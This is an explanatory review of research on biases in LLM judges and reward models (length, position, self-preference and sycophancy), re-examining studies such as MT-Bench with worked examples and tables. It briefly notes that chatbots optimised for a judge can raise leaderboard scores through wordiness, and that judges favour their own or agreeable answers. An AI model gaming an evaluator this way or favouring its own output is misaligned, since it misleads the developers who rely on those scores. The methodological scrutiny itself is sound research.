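# How robust are the widely cited biases of LLM judges and reward models?

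## How judges and reward models work, and what it takes to show that one is biased

Large language models now grade a good deal of the writing that other language models produce. A developer who wants to know whether a new chatbot is better than the old one can pay people to compare thousands of pairs of answers, or can use a language model, called an LLM judge, to pick the better answer in each pair. A reward model scores one answer at a time, and developers use the scores to train chatbots to give more of the kinds of answers that score highly. Developers use both as substitutes for human readers, who are slow and expensive.

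Researchers have reported that LLM judges and reward models are biased towards long answers, answers in a certain position, answers that the judge itself wrote, and answers that agree with the user. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) popularised the claims about length, position and self-written answers, which have since become standard warnings. It is less clear how well these claims hold up under careful testing, because an unbiased judge could have produced some of the numbers cited as evidence for them.

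### Prompting a judge

In pairwise judging, the prompt contains a question, two answers labeled A and B, and instructions. In a well-known example printed in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model has to write a short comparison and then give a verdict of A, B or a tie. The instructions also tell it to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but it may not comply.

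Other researchers make the judge choose between the two answers, with no option to declare a tie. They can then skip the written verdict and use the probability that the model assigns to the token "A" rather than "B", as Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) do in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* The probability carries more information than the verdict, since 0.95 and 0.55 both give "A" although 0.55 is close to a coin toss. But a judge that can't distinguish the better answer must still pick one, and a lot of apparent bias comes from those cases.

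In pointwise judging, the model scores one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. This scales better than pairwise comparison, because comparing 20 chatbots with each other takes 190 pairings, while scoring them takes 20 runs. But it can miss small differences in quality, since two slightly different answers may both get an 8.

### Training a reward model

A reward model usually starts life as an ordinary language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number, r. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which one they prefer, and fit the model to those choices with a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

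P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a person will choose A 82% of the time. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if they chose B, and training adjusts the scores to reduce it.

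Only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, so a score of 12 means nothing by itself. The formula also doesn't account for why people chose as they did. If the chosen answers in the data tend to be longer, then giving longer answers higher scores lowers the penalty, whether people cared about length or about something that came with it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same preference data, and that collecting more of it does not settle which is the true one.

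### The four biases

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is an effect of an answer's length on the verdict when its quality stays the same. Position bias is an effect of the answers' order on the verdict. Researchers usually test for position bias by swapping the two answers and measuring the flip rate, the share of pairs whose winner changes. A reward model that scores each answer separately cannot have this bias, because its input contains only one answer.

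A judge shows self-preference when it favours an answer more than the answer's quality warrants because the judge wrote it. It shows family preference when it does the same for answers from related models, such as another model from the same company. A judge or reward model shows sycophancy bias when it favours an answer for agreeing with the user's stated view, even though that view is wrong or unsupported.

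The qualifications in these definitions ("when its quality stays the same", "beyond what the answer's quality earns") are essential, but early measurements tended to leave them out. Somebody who says that a judge "has a length bias" may mean that its verdicts correlate with length, that length itself changes the verdict at fixed quality, or that this change makes the verdicts worse. People often switch between these claims, but the first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

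Even formal definitions of bias differ in whether they describe what changes a verdict or whether the verdict is wrong. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a systematic difference in score between two inputs that differ only in surface features with no bearing on meaning. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats bias as miscalibration on a group of answers. Under this definition, a judge that favors its own model family is overconfident about that family's answers, so when it reports 80% certainty it is right less than 80% of the time. Checking for this requires knowing the right verdicts.

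### Correlation and its confounders

It is easy to show that a feature correlates with higher scores by subtracting the average score of answers without it from the average score of answers with it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) calls this the naive method and gives an example of how it goes wrong. Suppose that the negative texts in a dataset contain more typos, and that a reward model gives lower scores to texts with typos. Under the naive method, the model will then appear to reward positive sentiment, even if sentiment has no effect on its scores. The typos are a confounder, a third factor tied to both the suspected cause and the score.

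Quality is the obvious confounder for self-preference, because a judge may prefer its own answer when that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bradley-Terry model in which the judge picks its own answer with probability sigmoid(q + b), where q is how much better its answer truly is than the rival's and b is its bias towards itself. An unbiased judge with a better answer (q = 1, b = 0) and a biased judge with an equally good answer (q = 0, b = 1) both pick their own answer 73% of the time, so the win rate alone can't show whether a judge is biased.

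Their remedy is to subtract the result an unbiased judge would have given. This requires a gold label for each pair, meaning a verdict that the study treats as correct. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct won 54.5% of the time according to the gold labels. As judge, it picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, so if anything it underrated them, though on 500 questions the gap is only eleven verdicts. Without the gold labels, it would have seemed to mildly favor itself, because its opponent, as judge, picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time.

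Gold labels come from checkable answers (a maths result, code that passes its tests), from people, or from other models. Chen and colleagues used the majority verdict of three models. When they compared it with human verdicts on 100 pairs, the overall win rates were close, 66% against 63%, but the two agreed on only 74 pairs. Disagreement on about a quarter of the labels is large when the bias being measured is a few percentage points. Disagreements that fall evenly on both sides cancel out in the average, but those caused by a preference the three models share with the judge would not. Roytburg and colleagues, who use the same kind of label for open-ended tasks, warn that it may carry biases unrelated to authorship.

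### A judge that guesses

Even with perfect gold labels, researchers can report self-preference where there is none if they use the wrong baseline. In a hypothetical case, a judge and a rival model each answer 1,000 questions, and the judge's answer is better on 700 of them. If the judge then compares all 1,000 pairs and always recognises the better answer, it chooses its own 70% of the time. Compared with a 50% baseline, that looks like 20 points of self-preference. Subtracting the 70% of pairs in which the gold labels favour the judge's answer gives the correct figure of zero.

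A more realistic judge would be unable to tell which answer is right on the 300 questions where it wrote the worse one, because it probably does not know the material. If it picks at random on those 300, it votes for itself 850 times, 15 percentage points above the share of questions where its answer was better, and it backs its own wrong answers half the time. The judge ignores who wrote each answer, but the result looks like self-preference even after controlling for quality, because when its own answer is the wrong one, any mistake it makes favours itself.

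Separating guessing from favouritism requires a matched control, which is a comparison case of similar quality without the suspected cause. Here, the control uses the same 300 questions but replaces the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. A judge that is only guessing will choose the other model's wrong answer as often as its own. The last column of the table adds a judge with a real self-preference.

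| Votes for the answer on trial | Always right | Guesses where it failed | Guesses, and favours itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own better answers (700) | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Its own worse answers (300) | 0 | 150 | 180 |
| Another model's worse answers, same 300 questions | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Overall vote for itself | 70% | 85% | 88% |
| Self-preference after the matched control | 0 points | 0 points | 10 points |

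Roytburg and colleagues build their definition on this comparison. For them self-preference is the excess probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior answer from another model. They also split the ordinary bias figure into two parts, credit the judge did not earn and merit it failed to recognise:

bias = (share of questions lost × rate of voting for itself there) − (share won × rate of voting against itself there)

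For the guessing judge that is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0 = 0.15, the same 15 points. Because the formula subtracts one term from the other, the two can cancel. If the judge had also rejected 150 of its 700 better answers, the total would have been zero, and the judge would have looked fair despite endorsing half of its own errors.

The matched control doesn't guarantee that the two wrong answers are similarly bad. Both lost to the same reference answer, but one may be nearly right and the other nonsense. The control also doesn't show why a judge favors its own mistake. The judge might find the reasoning convincing because it would reason the same way again, without recognizing the answer as its own.

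### Editing the answer

Researchers can test for a bias toward length or flattery more directly, by changing only that feature of an answer and checking whether the verdict changes. They usually have a language model rewrite the answer, but the model changes other features too.

Reber and colleagues demonstrated this by testing whether a film review's score depends on its starting with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6, then −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant. GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so comparing these two scores would wrongly credit the opening consonant with two points. Their fix is to have the model turn the rewrite back into a review that starts with a vowel, then compare the two rewrites. Both are free of typos and score −5.6, so the apparent effect disappears. The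 correction works when the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. If the rewriter tends to add facts when lengthening and drop them when shortening, rewriting twice will not remove the difference.

That is a real concern for length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses the double rewrite to build pairs for five features. Its sample of a padded answer about exercise is wordy, but it also mentions 30 minutes a day and cortisol, which the short version does not. A judge that picked the padded answer might be favoring its length or its extra content.

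*Judging the Judges* (2026) helps separate a bias toward length from a preference for quality by comparing original answers with both padded and truncated versions. A judge that simply favors length will choose the padded answer over the original and the original over the truncated one. A judge that responds to quality will choose the original both times, so the padded pairs distinguish the two. The truncated pairs identify judges that simply favor brevity, which would also reject the padding but would choose the truncated answer over the original. The study has only 25 truncated pairs, so the test is better suited to screening for bias than to measuring it.

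### When holding length fixed hides something

When researchers can't edit the answers, they can adjust for length statistically. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* for a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed baseline model's. They fitted a regression that predicts GPT-4's verdict from the chatbot's identity, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate how the chatbot would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

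Their paper calls length a confounder in some places and a mediator in others. A mediator is a factor through which a cause has its effect. If a chatbot's answers are longer because they are more thorough, length carries part of its real advantage, and holding length fixed removes some of that advantage. The adjustment can also overrate a chatbot that leaves things out. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports a test with deliberately concise GPT-4 answers. People preferred these answers to the baseline in 10.81% of cases and the unadjusted judge preferred them in 15.96%, while the length-controlled figure was 35.16%. That last figure may be a reasonable estimate of how the answers would do if they were longer, but it predicts people's opinion of the actual answers much less accurately than the unadjusted figure does.

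*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that when a chatbot's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the regression has no cases of equal length, so its estimate is a guess about answers that nobody has seen. Lamparth and colleagues object more broadly that all such corrections measure association rather than causation. Length directly improves quality by making an answer more complete, but it also correlates with hedging and sycophancy, and preference data alone cannot separate these effects.

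### Worse by whose standard?

Even if an experiment shows that length moves a judge's verdicts at fixed quality, this effect may make the verdicts more accurate. Suppose there are 200 pairs that the judge cannot separate on their merits, and the longer answer is better in 120 of them. Tossing a coin would get about 100 right, while always picking the longer answer would get 120. In a different set, full of padding, the same habit might get only 80. This is why *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* has to work out the conditions under which removing miscalibration also improves accuracy. Even when a clue like length does predict quality, Dubois and colleagues note that it can stop doing so once developers start optimising their chatbots for the judge.

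Showing that a judge is biased requires a standard for the right answer, and the usual standard is human preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people 100 edited pairs for each feature, took the majority of three votes, and argued that an ideal model would pick the edited answer about as often as people do. By that standard, LLM judges do badly on sycophancy: people chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, while the judges chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time. But people have stylistic preferences too. In a sample of reward-model training data, when only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, annotators chose that one 65.5% of the time, though some of those answers were no doubt also better in other ways. A model that picks the structured answer at the same rate matches the annotators, but anyone who thinks formatting should not count would still consider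 it biased.

The standard for calling a judge biased can change, as it did for AlpacaEval. Its designers did not correct for length at first because the people in their data had similar biases. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, chatbots could raise their scores by being wordy in ways that human readers would probably not have rewarded, so Dubois and colleagues added a length correction. It raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98, though this evidence is only suggestive (p = 0.07). They call the Arena a silver standard because its voters may also be swayed by surface features. A company trying to predict which chatbot its customers will pick would want a judge that shares their preference for longer answers, but a hospital checking whether answers are medically correct would not, so the same verdicts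 could pass the company's audit and fail the hospital's.

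## The 2023 MT-Bench study, where three of the four claims took hold

Zheng and colleagues set out to show that LLM judges work. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including maths and roleplay, and collected answers from six chatbots. They compared the verdicts of LLM judges with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first turn, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with each other 81%.

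The three biases appear in a section on the limitations of LLM judges, and there is much less evidence for them: 80 pairs of answers for position, 23 answers for length, and a comparison of win rates for self-preference. The judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, all long superseded. The warnings came from these models' scores, which don't show how a current judge behaves.

### Swapping two similar answers

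To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues wanted pairs of answers that were about equally good. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, with enough randomness that the two answers differed. Each judge compared every pair in both orders and could call a tie.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Unusable output |
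|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in all 60 of the pairs where it contradicted itself, and GPT-4 did so in 24 of 28. A judge choosing at random would also contradict itself often, but it would favour each position about equally. The splits are too uneven for chance, so the order affected the verdicts. Telling the judge to ignore the order hardly helped. With a shorter prompt that omitted both this warning and the request for an explanation, GPT-4 was inconsistent on only two more pairs.

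The researchers concluded that some of Claude-v1's preference was for the name "Assistant A". When they renamed the assistants in the prompt, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and it now favoured the second answer more often than the first (28.7% against 11.2%).

The bigger problem is the choice of pairs. The researchers warn that the two answers were very similar, and that even people sometimes could not tell them apart. When GPT-4 judged answers from different chatbots, it was consistent on 67.5% of pairs for GPT-3.5 against Claude-v1, which were close in quality, and on 98.8% (79 of 80 pairs) for GPT-3.5 against the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

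A month earlier, Wang, Li and colleagues had found a similar pattern in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023). They compared answers to 80 questions from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, with those from two rivals, and counted how often the result changed when they swapped the order of the answers.

| Judge | Vicuna-13B's rival | Vicuna's win rate when shown first | Vicuna's win rate when shown second | Results that changed |
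|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions when the answers were in one order and on two when they were in the other. The last row shows that the effect of order depends on the judge as well as on the quality gap between the answers. GPT-4 had little trouble separating Vicuna from Alpaca, but ChatGPT changed its verdict on more than half of the same pairs when their order changed. A weak judge can fail to distinguish answers that a good judge separates easily.

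The two studies also found opposite preferences. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, favoured the second answer in Wang and colleagues' test, while GPT-3.5 favoured the first in the MT-Bench test. The studies used different answers and different prompts. One prompt asked for scores and then an explanation, the other for an explanation and then a verdict. Changing the prompt alone can reverse the preference. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to theirs, GPT-3.5 switched from favouring the first answer to the second. The same examples raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, though the researchers caution that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

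Neither design can distinguish a judge that chooses by position despite detecting a difference in quality from one that does so only when it detects no difference. The first will get clear cases wrong, while the second mostly adds noise to close calls. Zheng and colleagues counted contradictory pairs as ties, which deals with most of that noise.

Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much position bias lowers accuracy, because three of them also labelled the 80 Vicuna-ChatGPT pairs by hand. They had GPT-4 explain itself before scoring and averaged six of its scores. With all six in one order, GPT-4 matched the majority label 60.9% of the time. Splitting the six between both orders raised this to 62.5%, or about one more question out of 80. ChatGPT rose from 55.6% to 58.7%, a gain of two or three questions. Position bias probably lowered accuracy more under the original prompt, since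 explaining first had already made ChatGPT much less sensitive to order. The size of the effect varies widely in newer judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them and found preferences for one position ranging from almost nothing to 19 percentage points.

### Padding a list

For the length test, Zheng and colleagues picked 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the reworded copy above the original, so a list of five items became ten. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer as better. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%).

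The padding usually didn't mislead GPT-4, the best judge in the study. But the test used only 23 answers, so the data are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 28%.

The reworded copy holds the content fixed, but a judge might fail the test without preferring longer answers. In the published example, about how cells turn DNA into proteins, GPT-3.5 rates the padded answer as more comprehensive and lists its "rephrased definitions" as a strength. It may have treated the repeats as extra content, which would be a failure of reading comprehension. The test has no comparison that would separate this from a preference for length itself.

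Position bias could also have contributed. In the printed example, the padded answer comes first, the position both failing judges favored, and the test description doesn't mention swapping the order. All three judges returned a tie when the two answers were identical, but this doesn't rule out position bias, since order swayed the same judges when the answers were merely similar. If the padded answer always came first, some of the 21 failures belong under position bias.

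Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, objected that the test covered only lists and did not compare the judges with people. They first had one small model write 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts, then had GPT-4 compare pairs of these answers in both orders. When the difference in length was large, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. They noted that this doesn't establish a bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

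Their second experiment used people as the standard. They took pairs of conversations from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which a person has marked the more helpful of the two, and calculated:

verbosity bias = (judge's error rate where the person chose the shorter one) − (judge's error rate where the person chose the longer one)

An error here means that the model disagreed with the person. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, so both disagreed with people much more often when people had chosen the shorter text.

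A judge with no bias could also get a high score, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Each pair has only one human vote, which may be mistaken. Suppose the longer text is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and voters pick the worse text 20% of the time regardless of length. They will choose the longer text 620 times, 60 of them by mistake, and the shorter text 380 times, 140 of them by mistake. A perfect judge disagrees with the voters only on their mistakes, which are 9.7% of the first group and 36.8% of the second. The difference gives it a "verbosity bias" of 0.27, not far below GPT-4's.

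Saito and colleagues argue that a judge that stands in for people only needs to reproduce their choices, right or wrong. That is reasonable when the choices reflect a stable preference, but no judge can reproduce random mistakes. The GPT-3.5 result is harder to dismiss, because random errors by the judge pull this measure towards zero. GPT-3.5 was probably less accurate than GPT-4, so it should have scored lower, but it scored higher. This suggests that at least some of its preference for length was real.

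Later researchers have cited the result as if the experiment had controlled for content. For example, *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that grade speech, cites it for the claim that people and LLM judges prefer longer responses "when content is otherwise equal". Neither of the two experiments met that condition. The direction of the preference also varies among newer judges. Of the five in *Judging the Judges*, three favoured expanded answers, one favoured concise ones and one was close to neutral.

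### Whether the judges favoured themselves

Zheng and colleagues tested for self-preference, which they called self-enhancement bias, without running a separate experiment. They compared each chatbot's win rate among the LLM judges with its win rate among the human voters. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. Both also favoured some of the other chatbots, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

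Citing limited data and small differences, the researchers wrote that their study "cannot determine whether the models exhibit a self-enhancement bias". They added that a controlled test would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite one model's answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

Using human votes as the baseline assumes that the voters were right. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's reasoning. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. A confident explanation may have persuaded them, but if GPT-4 had spotted real faults that they missed, some of its extra 10% was deserved.

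The handling of ties could also have inflated the gap. The win rates leave out ties, and the study counted a pair as a tie whenever the judge contradicted itself after the answers were swapped. For a judge as inconsistent as Claude-v1, this may discard many close pairs. Suppose a strong chatbot beats a weaker one on 38 of 40 easy questions and 32 of 60 close ones, for a win rate of 70%. If a judge contradicts itself on all the close questions, only the easy ones count, and the win rate rises to 95% without any favouritism. People could also declare ties, but they did not have to vote on the same pair twice in different orders. Discarding close pairs would raise the win rates of strong chatbots in general, which fits the observation that the judges favoured other chatbots besides themselves.

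### How an open question became a finding

The abstract of the MT-Bench paper lists self-enhancement bias with position and verbosity bias among the limitations the researchers examine. They say only in the body of the paper that they could not determine whether self-enhancement bias exists, so readers understandably came away with three findings instead of two.

In October 2023, about four months after the MT-Bench paper appeared, Saito and colleagues cited it when stating that language models tend to prefer their own answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) cites it as showing that LLM judges have this bias. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, cites it as documenting all three biases. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes the bias as judges "favoring their own family of models", a preference the MT-Bench researchers did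 not test for.

A later study also used the 10% figure as a baseline. *Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding* (2025) had language models write study guidance for students and then judge it. GPT-4-Turbo preferred its own guidance to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 76.7% of the time, and the study reports that this bias exceeds the earlier average for GPT-4, citing the MT-Bench paper. This comparison treats the 10% as a measurement of bias, which the MT-Bench paper declined to do. GPT-4-Turbo may also have written better guidance than the older model. Two other judges gave it a lower win rate, but neither was neutral, since one was GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other was Gemini-Pro, the third model in the comparison.

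Some papers cite more carefully. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites the MT-Bench paper for the term "self-enhancement bias" and other work for the effect. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), studies that control for quality find smaller effects than raw win rates suggest, and when Yang and colleagues gave 20 judges pairs of equally good answers, eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's.

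## Self-preference re-tested against other models' wrong answers

Zheng and colleagues left open whether judges favour their own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, concluded that they do. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summary with one by a person or another model. In one test it chose the summary it preferred, and in another it chose the one it thought it had written. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to its own summary, so 0.5 means no preference in the first test and no recognition in the second.

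| Model | Preference (XSUM) | Recognition (XSUM) | Preference (CNN) | Recognition (CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.912 | 0.747 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.582 | 0.535 | 0.431 | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 | 0.511 | 0.514 | 0.505 | 0.505 |

Only GPT-4 clearly favoured its own summaries on both datasets. GPT-3.5 slightly preferred other summaries on CNN. Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of pairs when the order changed, so its scores near 0.5 are mostly a result of choosing by position.

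The researchers suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 500 XSUM articles to recognise its own summaries. Its recognition score on XSUM rose to 0.896 and its preference score to 0.898. They also fine-tuned copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, and the relationship between recognition and preference followed the same trend line. They took this as evidence that the training procedure had not created the link between the two.

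The vowel result can also count against Panickssery and colleagues' claim that self-recognition causes self-preference. After vowel training on CNN articles, GPT-3.5 scored 0.176 for recognition and 0.171 for preference on that dataset. The two scores still moved together, although this copy had not been trained to recognise itself. All the prompts showed two summaries and asked for a "1" or a "2", so the training may have taught the model one rule for choosing, which it then applied to every question. Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence for the causal link initial. They also report that GPT-4's preference on XSUM followed the author labels when they swapped them, but that is an effect of the label rather than the prose.

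The larger gap is that the researchers did not collect human ratings of the texts' quality, which they list as a limitation. Their abstract nevertheless describes self-preference as favouring one's own text when human annotators consider the texts equally good. As indirect evidence, they point out that when two models judge the same pairs, their self-preference scores add up to more than 1, whereas the scores of two accurate judges would add up to exactly 1. But the sum can exceed 1 even if neither model favours itself. If GPT-4 writes the better summary 70% of the time and always spots it, while the other judge picks at random, their scores add up to 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2.

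### Correcting for quality alone

Chen, Wang and colleagues call their correction the DBG score. It is the judge's win rate in its own verdicts minus its win rate by the gold labels. They tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, by having each size compare its own AlpacaEval answers with those of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points, and the 14-billion version scored 2.1. They concluded that larger models are less biased and make better judges.

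Random judging would produce the same pattern. If a tiny model writes the better answer 8% of the time and judges at random, its DBG score is 42 points. A large model that writes the better answer about half the time and also judges at random would score close to zero.

The style experiment is more informative. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2. This suggests that the judge was responding partly to how its own answers were written, although the rewriting may also have fixed some bad answers.

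*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers, so it didn't need a model to produce the gold labels. The tasks were 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU knowledge test, and short Python programs (MBPP+). Eleven judges each compared their own answers with those of the same seven rival models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

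On MATH500 questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was correct 97.3% of the time when it chose its own. But when only the other model's answer was right, it still chose its own 86.2% of the time. Chen, Wei and colleagues call this harmful self-preference. On the maths and knowledge questions, they found that stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

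The 86.2% average is less reliable than it looks because it weights all seven rivals equally. The rate was 100% against each of five weaker rivals, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. A weak rival rarely solves a problem that Qwen2.5-72B fails, so the five 100% rates are based on only a few problems, yet they make up most of the average.

A judge may also favor its own wrong answer because it makes the same error when judging, in which case it would favor that answer whoever wrote it. The judges in this experiment had to give a verdict immediately, without working through the problem again. A matched control is needed to show whether authorship affects the verdict.

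### Adding another model's mistake

Roytburg and colleagues used such a control, testing only the questions on which the judge's answer had lost to a rival's by the gold label:

1. They recorded the probability that the judge votes for its own losing answer, averaged over both orders.
2. They looked for other models whose answers to the same question had also lost to the same rival.
3. They put each of those answers in place of the judge's own and recorded the probability again, averaging if there were several.
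4. They subtracted the second probability from the first to get the surplus for that question.

A paired t-test then checks whether the average surplus is above zero:

t = (average surplus) / (standard deviation of the surpluses / √N)

Both probabilities come from the same question and the same rival, so if the question is hard to judge, both rise and the effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

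For example, Qwen2.5-72B lost on 50 cases from MMLU. On average it gave its own wrong answer a 62.0% chance of being better, and other models' wrong answers 42.7%. The surplus is 19.3 percentage points (p < 0.0001). In terms of votes, that is about 31 out of 50 for its own mistakes and 21 for other models' mistakes. Without the control, all 31 would count as self-preference. (Chen, Wei and colleagues report 73.5% for the same judge and test, partly because they count verdicts, so that a probability of 0.6 becomes a whole vote.)

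Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments in this way: the news summaries, the open-ended tasks behind the DBG score, the checkable tasks, and reading-comprehension questions that Mahbub and Feng used. They report 37,448 comparisons across 16 models and nine datasets. Their main results table covers only cases where the judge's answer lost, and its rows add up to 23,399.

### What disappeared and what remained

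The surplus is zero or negative in 21 of the table's 54 combinations of judge and dataset. It is positive in the other 33, but in five of those it could easily be due to chance. In the 28 where it is positive and statistically significant, it ranges from 1 to 23 points and averages about 10.

The Qwen2.5 judges show both outcomes. The AlpacaEval figures below all come from comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, and all numbers are percentages or percentage points.

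| Qwen2.5 judge | AlpacaEval: votes for own worse answer | For others' worse answers | Surplus | MMLU: votes for own wrong answer | For others' wrong answers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 | – | – | – |
| 1.5B | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 | – | – | – |
| 3B | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 | 53.9 | 51.1 | 2.8 |
| 7B | 35.8 | 32.5 | 3.3 | 52.8 | 42.5 | 10.3 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 60.0 | 47.1 | 12.9 |
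| 32B | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 67.6 | 50.5 | 17.1 |
| 72B | – | – | – | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |

The 0.5B model, which had the very high DBG score, voted for its own worse answers half the time and for other models' worse answers just as often. The larger judges made fewer undeserved votes for themselves on AlpacaEval, but more of those votes were specific to their own answers. Large judges are therefore the better choice for avoiding wrong verdicts, as Chen, Wang and colleagues advise, but they also show more evidence of treating their own answers differently.

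Other families also kept a surplus, including 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU and 22.9 for Gemma-2-9B on AlpacaEval. The surplus remained significant in all six combinations for translation and truthfulness. On MATH500, by contrast, only the two largest Qwen judges had a significant surplus. On the Python programs, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates of voting for its own failures (25.8%) but the highest surplus (10.3 points).

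Roytburg and colleagues describe 89.6%, the figure most likely to be quoted from their work, in three different ways. In the abstract, it seems to be the share of self-preference covered by the findings that remain significant. In the body, it is the average share of measured self-preference that the judge's uncertainty explains. In a lay summary for the conference, they write that the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

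The results table supports the version in the body. For the 50 combinations outside the news summaries, the relative reductions average 89.6%, but some of them exceed 100%. Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, for example, goes from 18.7% to a surplus of −12.6 points, which counts as a 167% reduction and offsets, in the average, judges whose surplus barely shrank. The same table shows that the lay summary is wrong, since about half of the combinations kept a significant surplus.

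The t-test only checks whether the surplus is above zero, so a judge with a clearly negative surplus, which prefers other models' mistakes to its own, gets a p-value near 1 and looks unbiased. Qwen2.5-7B had a surplus of −6.5 points on the reading questions, with p = 1.000 and more than 2,000 cases, which is strong evidence of a difference in the opposite direction.

### Letting the judge reason first

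Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favour their own wrong answers less often if they reason step by step before the verdict. On MATH500, the rate fell from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71.0% to 56.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. But the rate also falls when a judge switches from favouring its own answer to calling a tie, so the judge may not have recognised that the other answer was right.

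Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control on five judges and called the results inconsistent. They write that self-preference on MMLU rose with reasoning. In their data, the uncorrected rate rose for four of the five judges, but the surplus fell for all five, for example from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama-3.3-70B and from 17.1 to 10.3 for Qwen2.5-32B. On the Python programs, the surplus fell for four of the five. On MATH500, it rose for three, including Qwen2.5-14B, which went from −2.8 to 18.4.

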